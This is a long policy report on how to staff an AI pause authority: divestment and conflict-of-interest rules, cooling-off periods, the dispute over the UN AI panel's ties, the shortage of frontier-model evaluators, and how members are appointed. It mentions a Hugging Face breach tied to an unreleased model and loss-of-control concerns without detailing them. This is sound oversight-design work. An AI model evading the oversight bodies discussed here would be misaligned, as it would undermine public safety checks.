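Recusal works in courts because a judge's shares in one company rarely affect the next case. An industry-wide halt affects every developer at once, so a member with ties to any developer has a stake in the decision. Even an order against a single company can help its rivals. Members with ties would have to recuse themselves from the most important votes, and if the law requires a fixed number of votes for a halt, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against.

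### A former researcher with $4 million of shares

Suppose a pause authority offers a technical seat to a former researcher who still holds $4 million of shares in her old company. A halt would probably cut the share price by 20%, which would cost her $800,000. With seven members and four votes needed, her vote matters only if the other six split three to three. In the earlier voting example, that happens 18.5% of the time when a run needs a halt, so voting for one would cost her an average of about $148,000 (0.185 × $800,000).

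Suppose a member owns $4 million of shares in an AI developer. A disaster would make them worthless, and a halt would prevent the disaster but reduce their value by $800,000. If *p* is the probability of disaster without a halt, her expected loss if work continues is *p* × $4 million. Judging by her own money alone, she would want a halt only when *p* is above 20%, whereas an authority that considers a missed halt 99 times as bad as a needless one should act at 1%. Her threshold would still be 20% if she owned only $4,000 of shares, but she would have little reason to care about losses that small.

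If she only discloses the shares, her colleagues can treat her arguments with suspicion, but she still loses $800,000 if a halt passes. If she recuses herself, she must miss votes on her old company, its rivals and the whole industry, so the authority would have a technical expert who can hardly ever vote.

A member who owns shares in a developer may be unable to sell them promptly if the company is private. Private companies commonly restrict transfers and let staff sell only in occasional rounds that the company organises. The developer would then control when a member of its regulator could become independent, and could do her a favour by arranging a sale. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling her what happens to them, does not help at first because she knows which shares went in. The government could buy the shares at an independent valuation, but the company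 might refuse the transfer, and the state would own part of a developer that it regulates. The cleanest solution is for her to take her seat only after she has sold the shares.

Once a company is public, a member who owns its shares can sell them on the open market, although employees and other early holders usually have to agree not to sell for up to 180 days. If she sells after reading the company's confidential safety case, she may be trading on inside information, and investors may take the sale as a warning. She should therefore sell before she sees any confidential evidence.

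Tax can make the sale expensive. If almost all of the $4 million is a long-term gain, US federal tax at the top rate of 23.8% comes to about $952,000, more than she would lose in the halt. She would owe tax on a later sale anyway, but having to pay now could make her turn down the seat. US officials who must sell can defer the tax if they obtain a certificate of divestiture before the sale and put the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds within 60 days. "Special government employees", who serve for up to 130 days a year, do not qualify, so a US law creating a part-time pause authority would have to extend the relief to its members.

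Even a diversified fund leaves her with a small stake. Suppose she puts the full $4 million into an index fund with a quarter of its money in chip, cloud and other technology companies, and a halt cuts their share prices by 10%. The fund falls by 2.5%, and she loses $100,000. US ethics rules exempt diversified funds, which is sensible for most officials. Banning them for this body would exclude almost anyone with a pension, but the rules could reasonably require a member with millions to invest to choose government bonds or a fund without technology shares.

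If she cannot sell within a few months, the authority should exclude her for now. It can still call her as a witness.

### What officials, drug advisers and auditors may own

US law makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part in a particular matter that affects their financial interests. The statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, also counts the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, and any organisation the official is negotiating with for a job. The penalty is up to one year in prison, or five if the violation is wilful. A "particular matter" can include a decision aimed at one identifiable industry, so the statute would probably apply to a halt of all frontier developers. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but a $4 million holding is far above any of the limits.

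The statute also allows waivers. The official who appoints a member of a federal advisory committee can decide that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, an expert group may similarly include people with potential conflicts, on certain conditions, if it cannot otherwise assemble the expertise it needs.

The longest record of such waivers comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of them, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Removing everyone with a conflict would usually have made the votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed the majority at any meeting they could analyse.

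A meeting in February 2005, just after the period Lurie and colleagues studied, turned out differently. The FDA asked 32 advisers whether Bextra, a painkiller, should stay on the market and whether Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn because of heart risks, could return. They voted 17 to 13 for Bextra and 17 to 15 for Vioxx. The New York Times then reported that ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the makers of such drugs, and that they had voted nine to one for each drug. Without them, the results would have been 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx. Within two months the FDA asked Bextra's maker to withdraw it, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

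Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study covered nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had about a 63% chance of voting in the company's favor, compared with 52% for members with no ties. The chance was 84% for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members who also had ties to its competitors were no more likely to favor the company than members with no ties.

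These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire doctors who already like their products. For a pause authority, though, the important result is the difference between one tie and several. Approving a drug helps its maker and hurts competitors, so ties to both may cancel out. An industry-wide halt hurts all developers, so each additional developer a member consults for would give that member another reason to oppose it.

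Auditors face stricter rules. The SEC bars everyone on the audit team of a listed US company, along with their spouses and dependants, from owning any shares in that company. The rules for the PCAOB, which regulates these auditors, are a closer model for a pause authority. Its board members may not receive any payment from an accounting firm while in office, except fixed retirement payments. The payments must be fixed because a former partner whose pension rose with the firm's profits would still have a financial interest in the firm. A pause authority can copy this rule and let members keep a fixed pension from a developer but no shares.

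### Standards for AI evaluators

Independence is harder to secure for the organisations that test AI models, because developers control their access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers typically invite or pay their evaluators. Payment creates a conflict of interest, but even a developer that only invites evaluators can limit what they see and publish.

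The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It applies to organisations that carry out evaluations, so it would be most useful for choosing the outside testers whose results reach the body's members. Charnock and colleagues propose writing similar protections into the contract between developer and evaluator. Developers could redact sensitive information, but evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.

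A California law passed in September 2026, SB 813, lets a state agency designate verification organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Developers do not have to use these organisations. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

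None of these measures covers the members who vote. An evaluation contract can specify who pays and who edits the report, but it cannot govern a member's shares, spouse's interests or next job. A pause authority needs rules for both evaluation contracts and members' personal ties. Its technical staff should meet the same standard as the members, because the staff choose what the members read.

### When an opinion should disqualify

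Publicly calling for a pause, or arguing against one, is not in itself a conflict of interest. The policy of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2024), defines a conflict as a situation where someone could secure a direct and material gain through the outcome of a report. This excludes holding a view that one believes to be correct and does not stand to gain from. The IPCC balances such views when it selects people.

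The IPCC policy covers only current interests, which is too narrow for a pause authority, whose members may be influenced more by the hope of a future job than by a current fee. But its treatment of opinion fits well. Someone who signed an open letter for a pause in 2023 could serve, and so could someone who has argued that a pause would let China take the lead. If either receives a salary from a campaign group or an industry association, the financial rules apply to that salary.

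American courts are quicker to disqualify officials for their stated opinions when they are judging a particular case than when they are making a general rule. In 1968 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Paul Rand Dixon, criticised a kind of advertising in a speech while a case about it was pending before him. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), an appeals court threw out the commission's order because a disinterested observer might conclude that he had prejudged the case. Another FTC chairman, Michael Pertschuk, publicly attacked television advertising to children, and advertisers tried to remove him from work on a general rule about it. In 1979 the same court held that officials who make general rules must step aside only if there is clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind".

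A pause authority will set the general threshold for a halt and also rule on particular models. A member who has written that frontier AI is moving too fast should be free to help set the threshold. But if a member has announced, before seeing the safety case, that a developer's new model is safe or must never run, that member should sit out the case. Recusal works here because the member has prejudged one model rather than the whole industry.

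The rules should exclude any candidate who promises to vote one way whatever the evidence, whether the promise is never to order a halt or never to allow work to resume.

### Cooling-off periods

Most existing cooling-off periods last one or two years. New US officials generally have to avoid matters involving a former employer for one year. An audit firm cannot audit a listed US company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on the company's audit for the firm during the previous year. Former European commissioners may not lobby the European Commission for two years, or three if they were its president.

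A two-year wait before joining a pause authority seems a reasonable compromise between letting old loyalties fade and keeping a researcher's knowledge current. This is a judgement, since no study has compared different lengths for AI researchers. The wait should begin when the person receives their last payment or grant of shares, which may be long after they leave the job.

For two years after leaving the body, members should not be allowed to work or consult for frontier developers, their main suppliers or any fund that invests heavily in them. Otherwise a developer could offer a member a job starting the month after an important vote. A former member who could earn $1 million a year at a developer but earns $250,000 at a university would lose $1.5 million over the two years, almost twice the loss in the share example. Paying former members part of their salary from the body during the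 ban would reduce that loss, but not by much when the pay gap is this large.

Cooling-off periods can also protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest writing them into evaluators' contracts, along with vetting, because someone who has worked inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. Members of a pause authority would see every developer's secrets, which is a further reason to require a cooling-off period after they leave.

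Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer or taken its money would leave too few qualified candidates, both for a pause authority and for the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose. The rules should be strict about current ties, which bias a member most and which most people can end, and more lenient about old ones.

### The dispute over the UN's scientific panel

A September 2026 dispute over the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI showed what can happen when a body relies on disclosure alone. The panel's 40 members assess research and have no power to regulate. On 21 September the panel published its findings on the Hugging Face breach. Its co-chair, Bengio, said the incident raised serious questions about how companies train AI agents, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

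Four days later the British newspaper Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". The word could mean only that some members had declared interests, as the rules required, or that someone had broken the rules. The panel's first report, in July, included no individual declarations that might show which was true.

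Public documents support part of the allegation. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) lists the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. None of these four was among the first backers that OpenAI named in 2015 or Anthropic named in 2021. But one member's institution shares backers with both companies. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. LawZero's donors at its launch in 2025 included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round; Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI the $30 million; and Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt had also invested in Anthropic.

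These donations gave Bengio no shares in either company, and they do not show that anyone influenced the panel. Other members have more direct ties. When the UN announced the panel in February, Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that its members included Joelle Barral, a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a researcher at Microsoft. Google and Microsoft both build AI systems, and they own stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively.

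Even if Ahmed's allegation is entirely correct, the rules permitted all of this as long as members declared their conflicts of interest. A draft that the UN (2025) circulated in June 2025 only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), required candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and members to keep doing so after their appointment. Voluntary contributions to the panel also had to be public. But the resolution did not require the UN to publish members' declarations, and it contained no rules on recusal or divestment.

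The UN's *FAQ*, which predates the dispute, presents disclosure and service in a personal capacity as the safeguards of the panel's impartiality. Governments had been unable to agree on much more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they adopted a vague resolution that left open how the panel would get its rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy.

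Tucker and colleagues had warned about the gap in July. They wrote that the missing declarations were "not evidence of capture" but meant the public had to take the panel's independence on trust. They compared three systems. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. For the UN panel, they recommended public declarations and a committee with rules on recusal. The article's own disclosures show how common such ties are. Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the site that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network.

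Even a known tie may not reveal which way a member leans. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (October 2026) argued that the UN's AI panel had treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of model alignment and neglected corporate liability. That emphasis would suit developers, but the panel also found that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, which developers are unlikely to have welcomed.

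The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of conflicts of interest can undermine the reports of fully competent panels. The stakes would be higher for a pause authority, because a developer could use such an allegation in court to suspend a halt order. Publishing candidates' declarations of interest before appointment would help. The EU's scientific panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one, and its members must declare their own interests and those of close family. The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed a two-week deadline for publishing these declarations. The institute has campaigned for a pause, but publication would reveal ties to campaigners as well as to industry.

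Someone also has to check the declarations. UN Watch (2026), an advocacy group highly critical of the UN's human rights experts, compared the experts' declarations with tax filings and grant records. It claims the declarations omitted $11.8 million of about $88 million in outside support, or roughly 13%. Nobody has independently confirmed the total, but a pause authority's ethics officer could check every candidate the same way.

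The authority should settle objections to its members' ties before it votes on a halt. In international arbitration, guidelines from the International Bar Association generally give a party that learns of an arbitrator's tie 30 days to object before it loses the right to. The authority could similarly publish each appointment and declaration, give developers and the public 30 days to object, and have an outside ethics officer rule on each objection. A developer that later received a halt order could then challenge a member only over a tie that the member had hidden or that had arisen since.

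## Finding enough qualified people outside the laboratories

Strict rules on ties to developers shrink an already short list of candidates. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of frontier developers. Nobody has counted these people, but figures on doctorates, pay and staffing give a fair idea of where they work.

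### Where the experts work and what they earn

In 2011, 40.9% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry and 41.6% into academia. By 2022, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia, leaving 9.3% for government and everything else. Doctorates are only a rough guide to the supply of qualified people, because "industry" includes banks and carmakers, and many good evaluators don't have a doctorate. A federal job notice, CAISI's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, requires technical experience and does not accept education in its place.

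Pay probably explains part of the shift. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, while salaries for most US civil servants cannot exceed roughly $200,000. CAISI's regular budget of $10 million a year would cover average stock awards for six OpenAI employees. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

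The public bodies are small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It has over three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators. METR had a few dozen staff. OpenAI alone had about 4,000 employees by the end of 2025.

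Reports of the funding gap between AISI and CAISI differ because CAISI's money comes from two places. AISI's annual budget is about £66 million ($88 million), according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That is almost nine times CAISI's regular $10 million, but about six times the $15 million it has this year counting half of a two-year federal loan. The gap will probably widen, since in October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

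More money would not solve all of CAISI's recruitment problems. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and by November the centre, which the administration had renamed CAISSI, still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Anyone considering leaving a well-paid job for CAISI will have heard about the turnover.

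### A shortage of people or a shortage of access

Outsiders who never work with unreleased models will gradually lose the skill of evaluating them. The model involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have studied its behavior beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. Kalkar and colleagues report that some developers also give evaluators very little time to finish.

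A shortage of people and a shortage of access call for different remedies, and METR's work in 2026 gives evidence of both. At Anthropic, good access let a single tester find previously unknown weaknesses, which suggests that access had been the main obstacle. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had so much material to analyze that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. More people would have helped, although the investigators also lacked access to the model.

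CAISI's record is harder to interpret. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes the testing agreements it announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government suspended the model. Yet Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI's smaller staff may be the reason, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so it may have found more than outsiders know.

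### A selection funnel

Suppose a pause authority looks for technical members among 1,000 people who have evaluated frontier models. The numbers below are an illustration.

| Requirement | People left | Share who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Has evaluated frontier models | 1,000 | |
| Does not work for a developer | 400 | 40% |
| Has no disqualifying tie | 200 | 50% |
| Can get a security clearance | 80 | 40% |
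| Accepts the pay and the later job restrictions | 20 | 25% |

Real figures can be used to test two of these assumptions. If evaluators were as likely to work in industry as people with new AI doctorates, only 293 would pass the first test and about 15 would remain at the end. Those numbers are probably too low, because most companies do not develop frontier AI. The clearance figure looks realistic for the United States, which normally clears only its own citizens. The *AI Index Report 2022* found that international students earned 60.5% of new AI doctorates in North America in 2020. If the 200 candidates had the same mix, only 79 would meet the citizenship requirement, though some foreign graduates later become citizens. There seem to be no comparable figures for disqualifying ties, or for how many people would accept the pay and restrictions.

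The ban on developers' employees excludes 600 people, more than any other step. But dropping it would make almost nobody else eligible, because a current job at a developer also counts as a disqualifying tie. The last step excludes the largest share, three quarters of those who reach it.

Relaxing any of the other rules could at least double the number of candidates, but raising pay would do the least harm. Admitting people with disqualifying ties would leave 40 candidates instead of 20, but developers or campaigners could then have a financial hold on the members. Dropping the clearance requirement would leave 50, but members without clearance could not read classified intelligence and would have to trust a summary. If half of the final 80 accepted the terms instead of a quarter, there would be 40 candidates, with no loss of independence or secrecy. Paying seven full-time members $600,000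 each instead of $200,000 would cost an extra $2.8 million a year. Nobody knows whether that would double the number who accept, and some would still refuse because of the ban on later jobs.

Twenty candidates would be enough to start with, but would not last. A body with four technical members and two technical alternates, each serving a single three-year term, would need 20 people over a decade. They would also have to cover evaluation, safety arguments and cybersecurity. The same 20 people could not also serve as the body's technical staff.

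### A few members and a larger staff

The main remedy is to have a few members judge evidence that a larger technical staff produces. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this arrangement at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 employees for 54 nuclear power plants. Lower levels of the agency usually license individual plants, and the commissioners settle disputes and appeals.

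A pause authority would oversee far fewer sites, though the systems in them change much faster than reactors. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment in at least three areas: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models remain aligned with what people intend. Assigning two testers to each area at each of six developers would take 36 people. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $14.4 million a year, which is more than CAISI's regular budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, told the July hearing that it would need $100 million a year, well above the cost of these testers.

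Finding 36 testers is easier than finding 36 members, because no tester needs the full range of skills and only those who handle classified material need a clearance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest dividing findings from the start into public ratings, details confidential to the developer, and classified details, with a small cleared group to handle the government's intelligence. Without this division, secrecy could spread to every test and exclude foreign or newly hired staff.

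The division of work makes members depend on other people's accounts, which can be dangerous, as the NRC found at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In autumn 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year because similar reactors had developed cracks. The operator, FirstEnergy, presented its past inspections as reassuring, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. In 2006, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and paid $28 million.

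The NRC had plenty of experts and kept inspectors at the plant, but it relied on the company's description of the lid when it could have insisted on seeing it. Members of a pause authority should be able to identify the claim a safety case most depends on and trace it to the original test results. They should also be able to name a test that could change their vote and order the staff to run it. If the developer says the test would take too long, members should be able to judge whether that is true.

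A body's own staff can also mislead it, even without lying. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers reversed the advice, and the presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the original recommendation. A pause authority could similarly miss a tester's doubt if a team leader left it out when condensing a 50-page report to two pages.

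Letting staff write to all the members guards against this, but staff also need a formal way to disagree. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the NRC's Differing Professional Opinions process, in which a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection, ideally with nobody from the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal if the panel rejects the objection. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a colleague present the case so that the employee can stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels.

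Members can lose their skills too. They could spend a week or two each year running tests with the staff, which would also show them what the summaries leave out. Forensic laboratories test their examiners with simulated cases, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such cases in evaluators' routine work. A pause authority could occasionally circulate a safety case with a planted flaw to see whether the staff report it and whether the members ask about it.

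### Better pay

Paying above its usual rates can help a government recruit technical staff, as AISI has done. In 2025 it advertised senior technical jobs at £145,000, made up of a £68,770 civil service salary and a £76,230 "technical talent allowance". Its technical team grew larger than those of most independent evaluators, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The allowance cannot be the whole explanation, since £145,000 is still a small fraction of what a developer pays. AISI also offers staff early access to models and influence inside government, which CAISI has struggled to match.

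A body outside the civil service can pay more than the government does. Brundage and colleagues consider this critical for overseeing such a lucrative industry, and take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model. For years the PCAOB paid its board members about $547,000 a year and its chair about $673,000. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves the PCAOB's budget, cut the members' pay by 42% and the chair's by 52% for 2026. Someone who gave up a career for a seat would want more secure pay, so the law should set members' pay by a formula and protect it for the length of their term.

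CAISI can already hire without the usual ranking of applicants, on the legal ground that its parent agency has a "severe shortage of candidates". The agency also has its own pay system. Appointments under the notice last up to four years and include a trial year. Employees may be dismissed at the end of that year unless the agency certifies that keeping them "advances the public interest". Faster hiring will not make these terms attractive to someone with a secure job at a developer.

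### Borrowing people from developers

Secondment, in which a company lends its staff for a fixed period, brings in current knowledge immediately. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to lend technical staff to build shared testing tools. But these employees return to the developer when the loan ends, so they have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration took a similar arrangement much further when it authorised Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39% of these employees reported undue pressure. Two crashes of the company's 737 MAX then killed 346 people. In 2020, investigators for a House committee found that some of these employees had known about safety concerns and failed to report them to the regulator.

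The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, uses a safer arrangement. It lets aircraft makers' employees help gather facts at a crash site, since they know the aircraft best, but it writes the analysis without them. Seconded AI researchers could likewise explain a company's systems and build tools, as long as the authority's own staff check the tools and write every assessment.

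### Universities, other industries and foreign specialists

Brundage and colleagues see academia as a large talent pool that auditors have hardly used. Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have the technical skills, and could learn the rest through paid auditing work and some extra training. The training matters because few of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey knew the main ideas about catastrophic risk. AISI has already recruited two Oxford professors, Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, as research directors. Students are a riskier choice because many will soon want a job at a developer.

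Other fields can supply people who already know how to protect secrets or attack a computer system. Transformer reports that in September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. Brundage and colleagues note that there are already many established security auditing firms, whose specialists break into systems to test them. The authority could hire these people sooner than it could train machine-learning researchers in security, and many of those from intelligence or defence already hold clearances.

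Recruiting foreign nationals would enlarge the pool further. AISI's job notices have encouraged people of any nationality to apply, even if they do not meet the standard rules. The wartime atomic bomb project shows both the benefit and the risk. The British scientists who joined it at Los Alamos included Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees from Nazism who had explained in 1940 how a small amount of uranium could make a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, another refugee in the group, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. He had become a British citizen and passed British vetting, so a rule based on citizenship alone would not have stopped him. Giving each person access only to the models they need to test is a better safeguard.

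### Fellowships and scholarships

Fellowships bring specialists into government for a year or two, but they need funding. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced a group of AI fellows who would spend a year building software for transport, public safety and national security, with $1 million from Meta. An AI developer's money may be acceptable for software that helps councils plan road repairs, but a pause authority might have to halt that developer's work. The authority could copy the one-year format but would need a different funder.

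Scholarships given in return for public service are a slower way to find qualified people, and they create an obligation to the government. The US CyberCorps programme, which pays for cybersecurity degrees in exchange for a period of government work, has trained thousands of people. In 2025, however, a federal hiring freeze left many graduates unable to find a qualifying job, and those who never find one may have to repay the money. A pause authority that funds students should guarantee them posts.

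### Guaranteed access

However they are recruited, evaluators cannot keep their skills current without testing the latest models. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to commit funding and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either. For a pause authority, the law can require developers to provide access as a condition of operating, so that staff would keep it even if a developer disliked their last report.

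Bodies can come to depend on access that developers give voluntarily. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the UK's new biosecurity initiative received £165 million in the autumn budget, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits and access. The companies may therefore contribute more than the government. If they withdrew their support after a critical finding, the initiative would lose much of its capacity.

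Wider access would also let more people practise testing models. An outsider who tests a public model too aggressively can have their account suspended or be sued under the developer's terms of service. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect researchers from such penalties if they test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. This would not give anyone access to unreleased models, but more people could show their skill on released ones, and the authority could recruit the best of them.

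### Making evaluation a profession

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026, argue that these measures should create a lasting profession. Two of the three gained direct experience of government recruitment, Vinh Nguyen as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the agency that houses CAISI. They regard people who can test frontier systems in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource. They recommend stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and conflict-of-interest rules that keep evaluators from treating the work as a brief step toward a job with a developer.

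Kratsios prefers "tours of duty", in which talented people serve in government for a limited time. Tours keep the staff's knowledge current and require a shorter commitment from each recruit. But evaluators who expect to apply to a developer in two years may soften a finding now. Career evaluators have less reason to please the industry, but without regular access to new models, their experience would become outdated. A pause authority seems best served by a permanent core of testers with guaranteed access to new models, plus people on tours who bring recent knowledge.

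A profession also needs a way to recognise competence, but Kalkar and colleagues observe that the criteria and institutions for certifying AI evaluators do not yet exist. They propose a credential like those for privacy professionals, one of which must be renewed every two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Strict certification could reduce the pool of evaluators at first, so Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work while they learn. All of this would take years, so a pause authority that opened soon would have to begin with borrowed and retrained people.

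### Does the shortage serve the developers?

Kalkar and colleagues come closest to questioning how the field defines the shortage. They accept that there are few qualified evaluators, but argue that the field also lacks breadth. Because many current evaluators share professional circles and ideas about risk with developers' employees, they warn of a "monoculture" and would bring in people who know interviewing, risk analysis and the settings where organisations use AI.

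Kalkar and colleagues' argument suggests that the shortage could benefit the largest companies. If only people who have tested an unreleased model count as qualified, developers decide who is qualified by choosing whom to give access. They can also say that nobody else understands the technology well enough to regulate it, which would leave the checking to people they trained or selected. Kalkar and colleagues do not accuse developers of restricting access for this purpose, and security and trade secrets are legitimate reasons to restrict it.

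The wider definition better fits the everyday uses of AI that mainly concern Kalkar and colleagues, such as software that screens job applicants, where knowledge of hiring may matter more than knowledge of how a model was trained. A vote on a training run depends more on the narrow skills. Some of the paper's contributors work for Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and could benefit from a broader market.

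A pause authority can still avoid worsening the shortage by requiring recent experience of frontier models only for the seats that need it. The member who judges evaluations needs that experience, but the member who judges safety arguments could come from nuclear power or aviation and learn about the models from the technical staff. The initial pool of 1,000 people would then have to fill only some of the technical seats.

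## Who nominates, screens and appoints the members

Whoever applies the rules on expertise, balance and ties to actual candidates can interpret them loosely for friends and strictly for critics. The law that creates a pause authority therefore also has to specify who nominates, screens and appoints its members.

Filling a seat takes up to five steps. Someone defines the seat, for example as one for an evaluator with recent experience of frontier models. Someone gathers names, someone checks the candidates' competence and ties, and someone chooses. In many systems, another body then has to confirm the choice.

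Each step can affect who is appointed. The definition of "expert" can decide how a panel leans, as the gap between professional groups in Field's survey suggests. If nobody nominates a critic, no record will show that the critic was missing. A confirming body can block a candidate by never holding a vote. When one actor controls all five steps, nobody else learns who the alternatives were.

Suppose 20 people qualify for four technical seats, as in the earlier example, and each person's willingness to vote for a halt is a random number from 0 to 100. Four members picked at random would average 50. A president who dislikes halts and can pick anyone would take the four least willing, who would average about 12. If a separate committee first draws up a random shortlist of three for each seat, the president can still pick the least willing person on each list, but those four would average 25.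 (The *i*th lowest of *k* such numbers averages 100*i*/(*k* + 1).) A president who also defined the seats and screened the candidates could choose people from outside the 20.

### Presidents, senates and two nuclear boards

The president nominates the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Senate confirms them. Their five-year terms end in different years, and no more than three members may belong to one party. The president alone chooses the chair from among them. In January 2026, Ho Nieh replaced David Wright as chair without a Senate vote, and Wright stayed on as a commissioner.

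This procedure's usual weakness is that presidents nominate people who share their aims. In *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, Senator Shelley Moore Capito (2026) credited Nieh with carrying out a presidential executive order as well as an act of Congress, and welcomed a new mission statement that reflects the need to "rapidly expand nuclear capacity". Elected leaders are entitled to want that expansion, and the NRC still has to keep reactors safe. But a president who opposed any slowdown in AI could use the same procedure to fill a pause authority with members who would never order a pause.

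The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees safety at U.S. nuclear weapons sites, has stricter rules. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires the board's five members to have expertise in nuclear safety and bars them from working for the Department of Energy or its contractors, or having a significant financial relationship with them. Here too, no more than three members may belong to the same party. Since 2019 the National Academy of Sciences has also had to keep a list of qualified people to help the president choose members.

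The president does not have to use the list or choose anyone promptly. The board also sent the White House its own list of possible nominees before it first lost its quorum, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The shortage of members has continued anyway.

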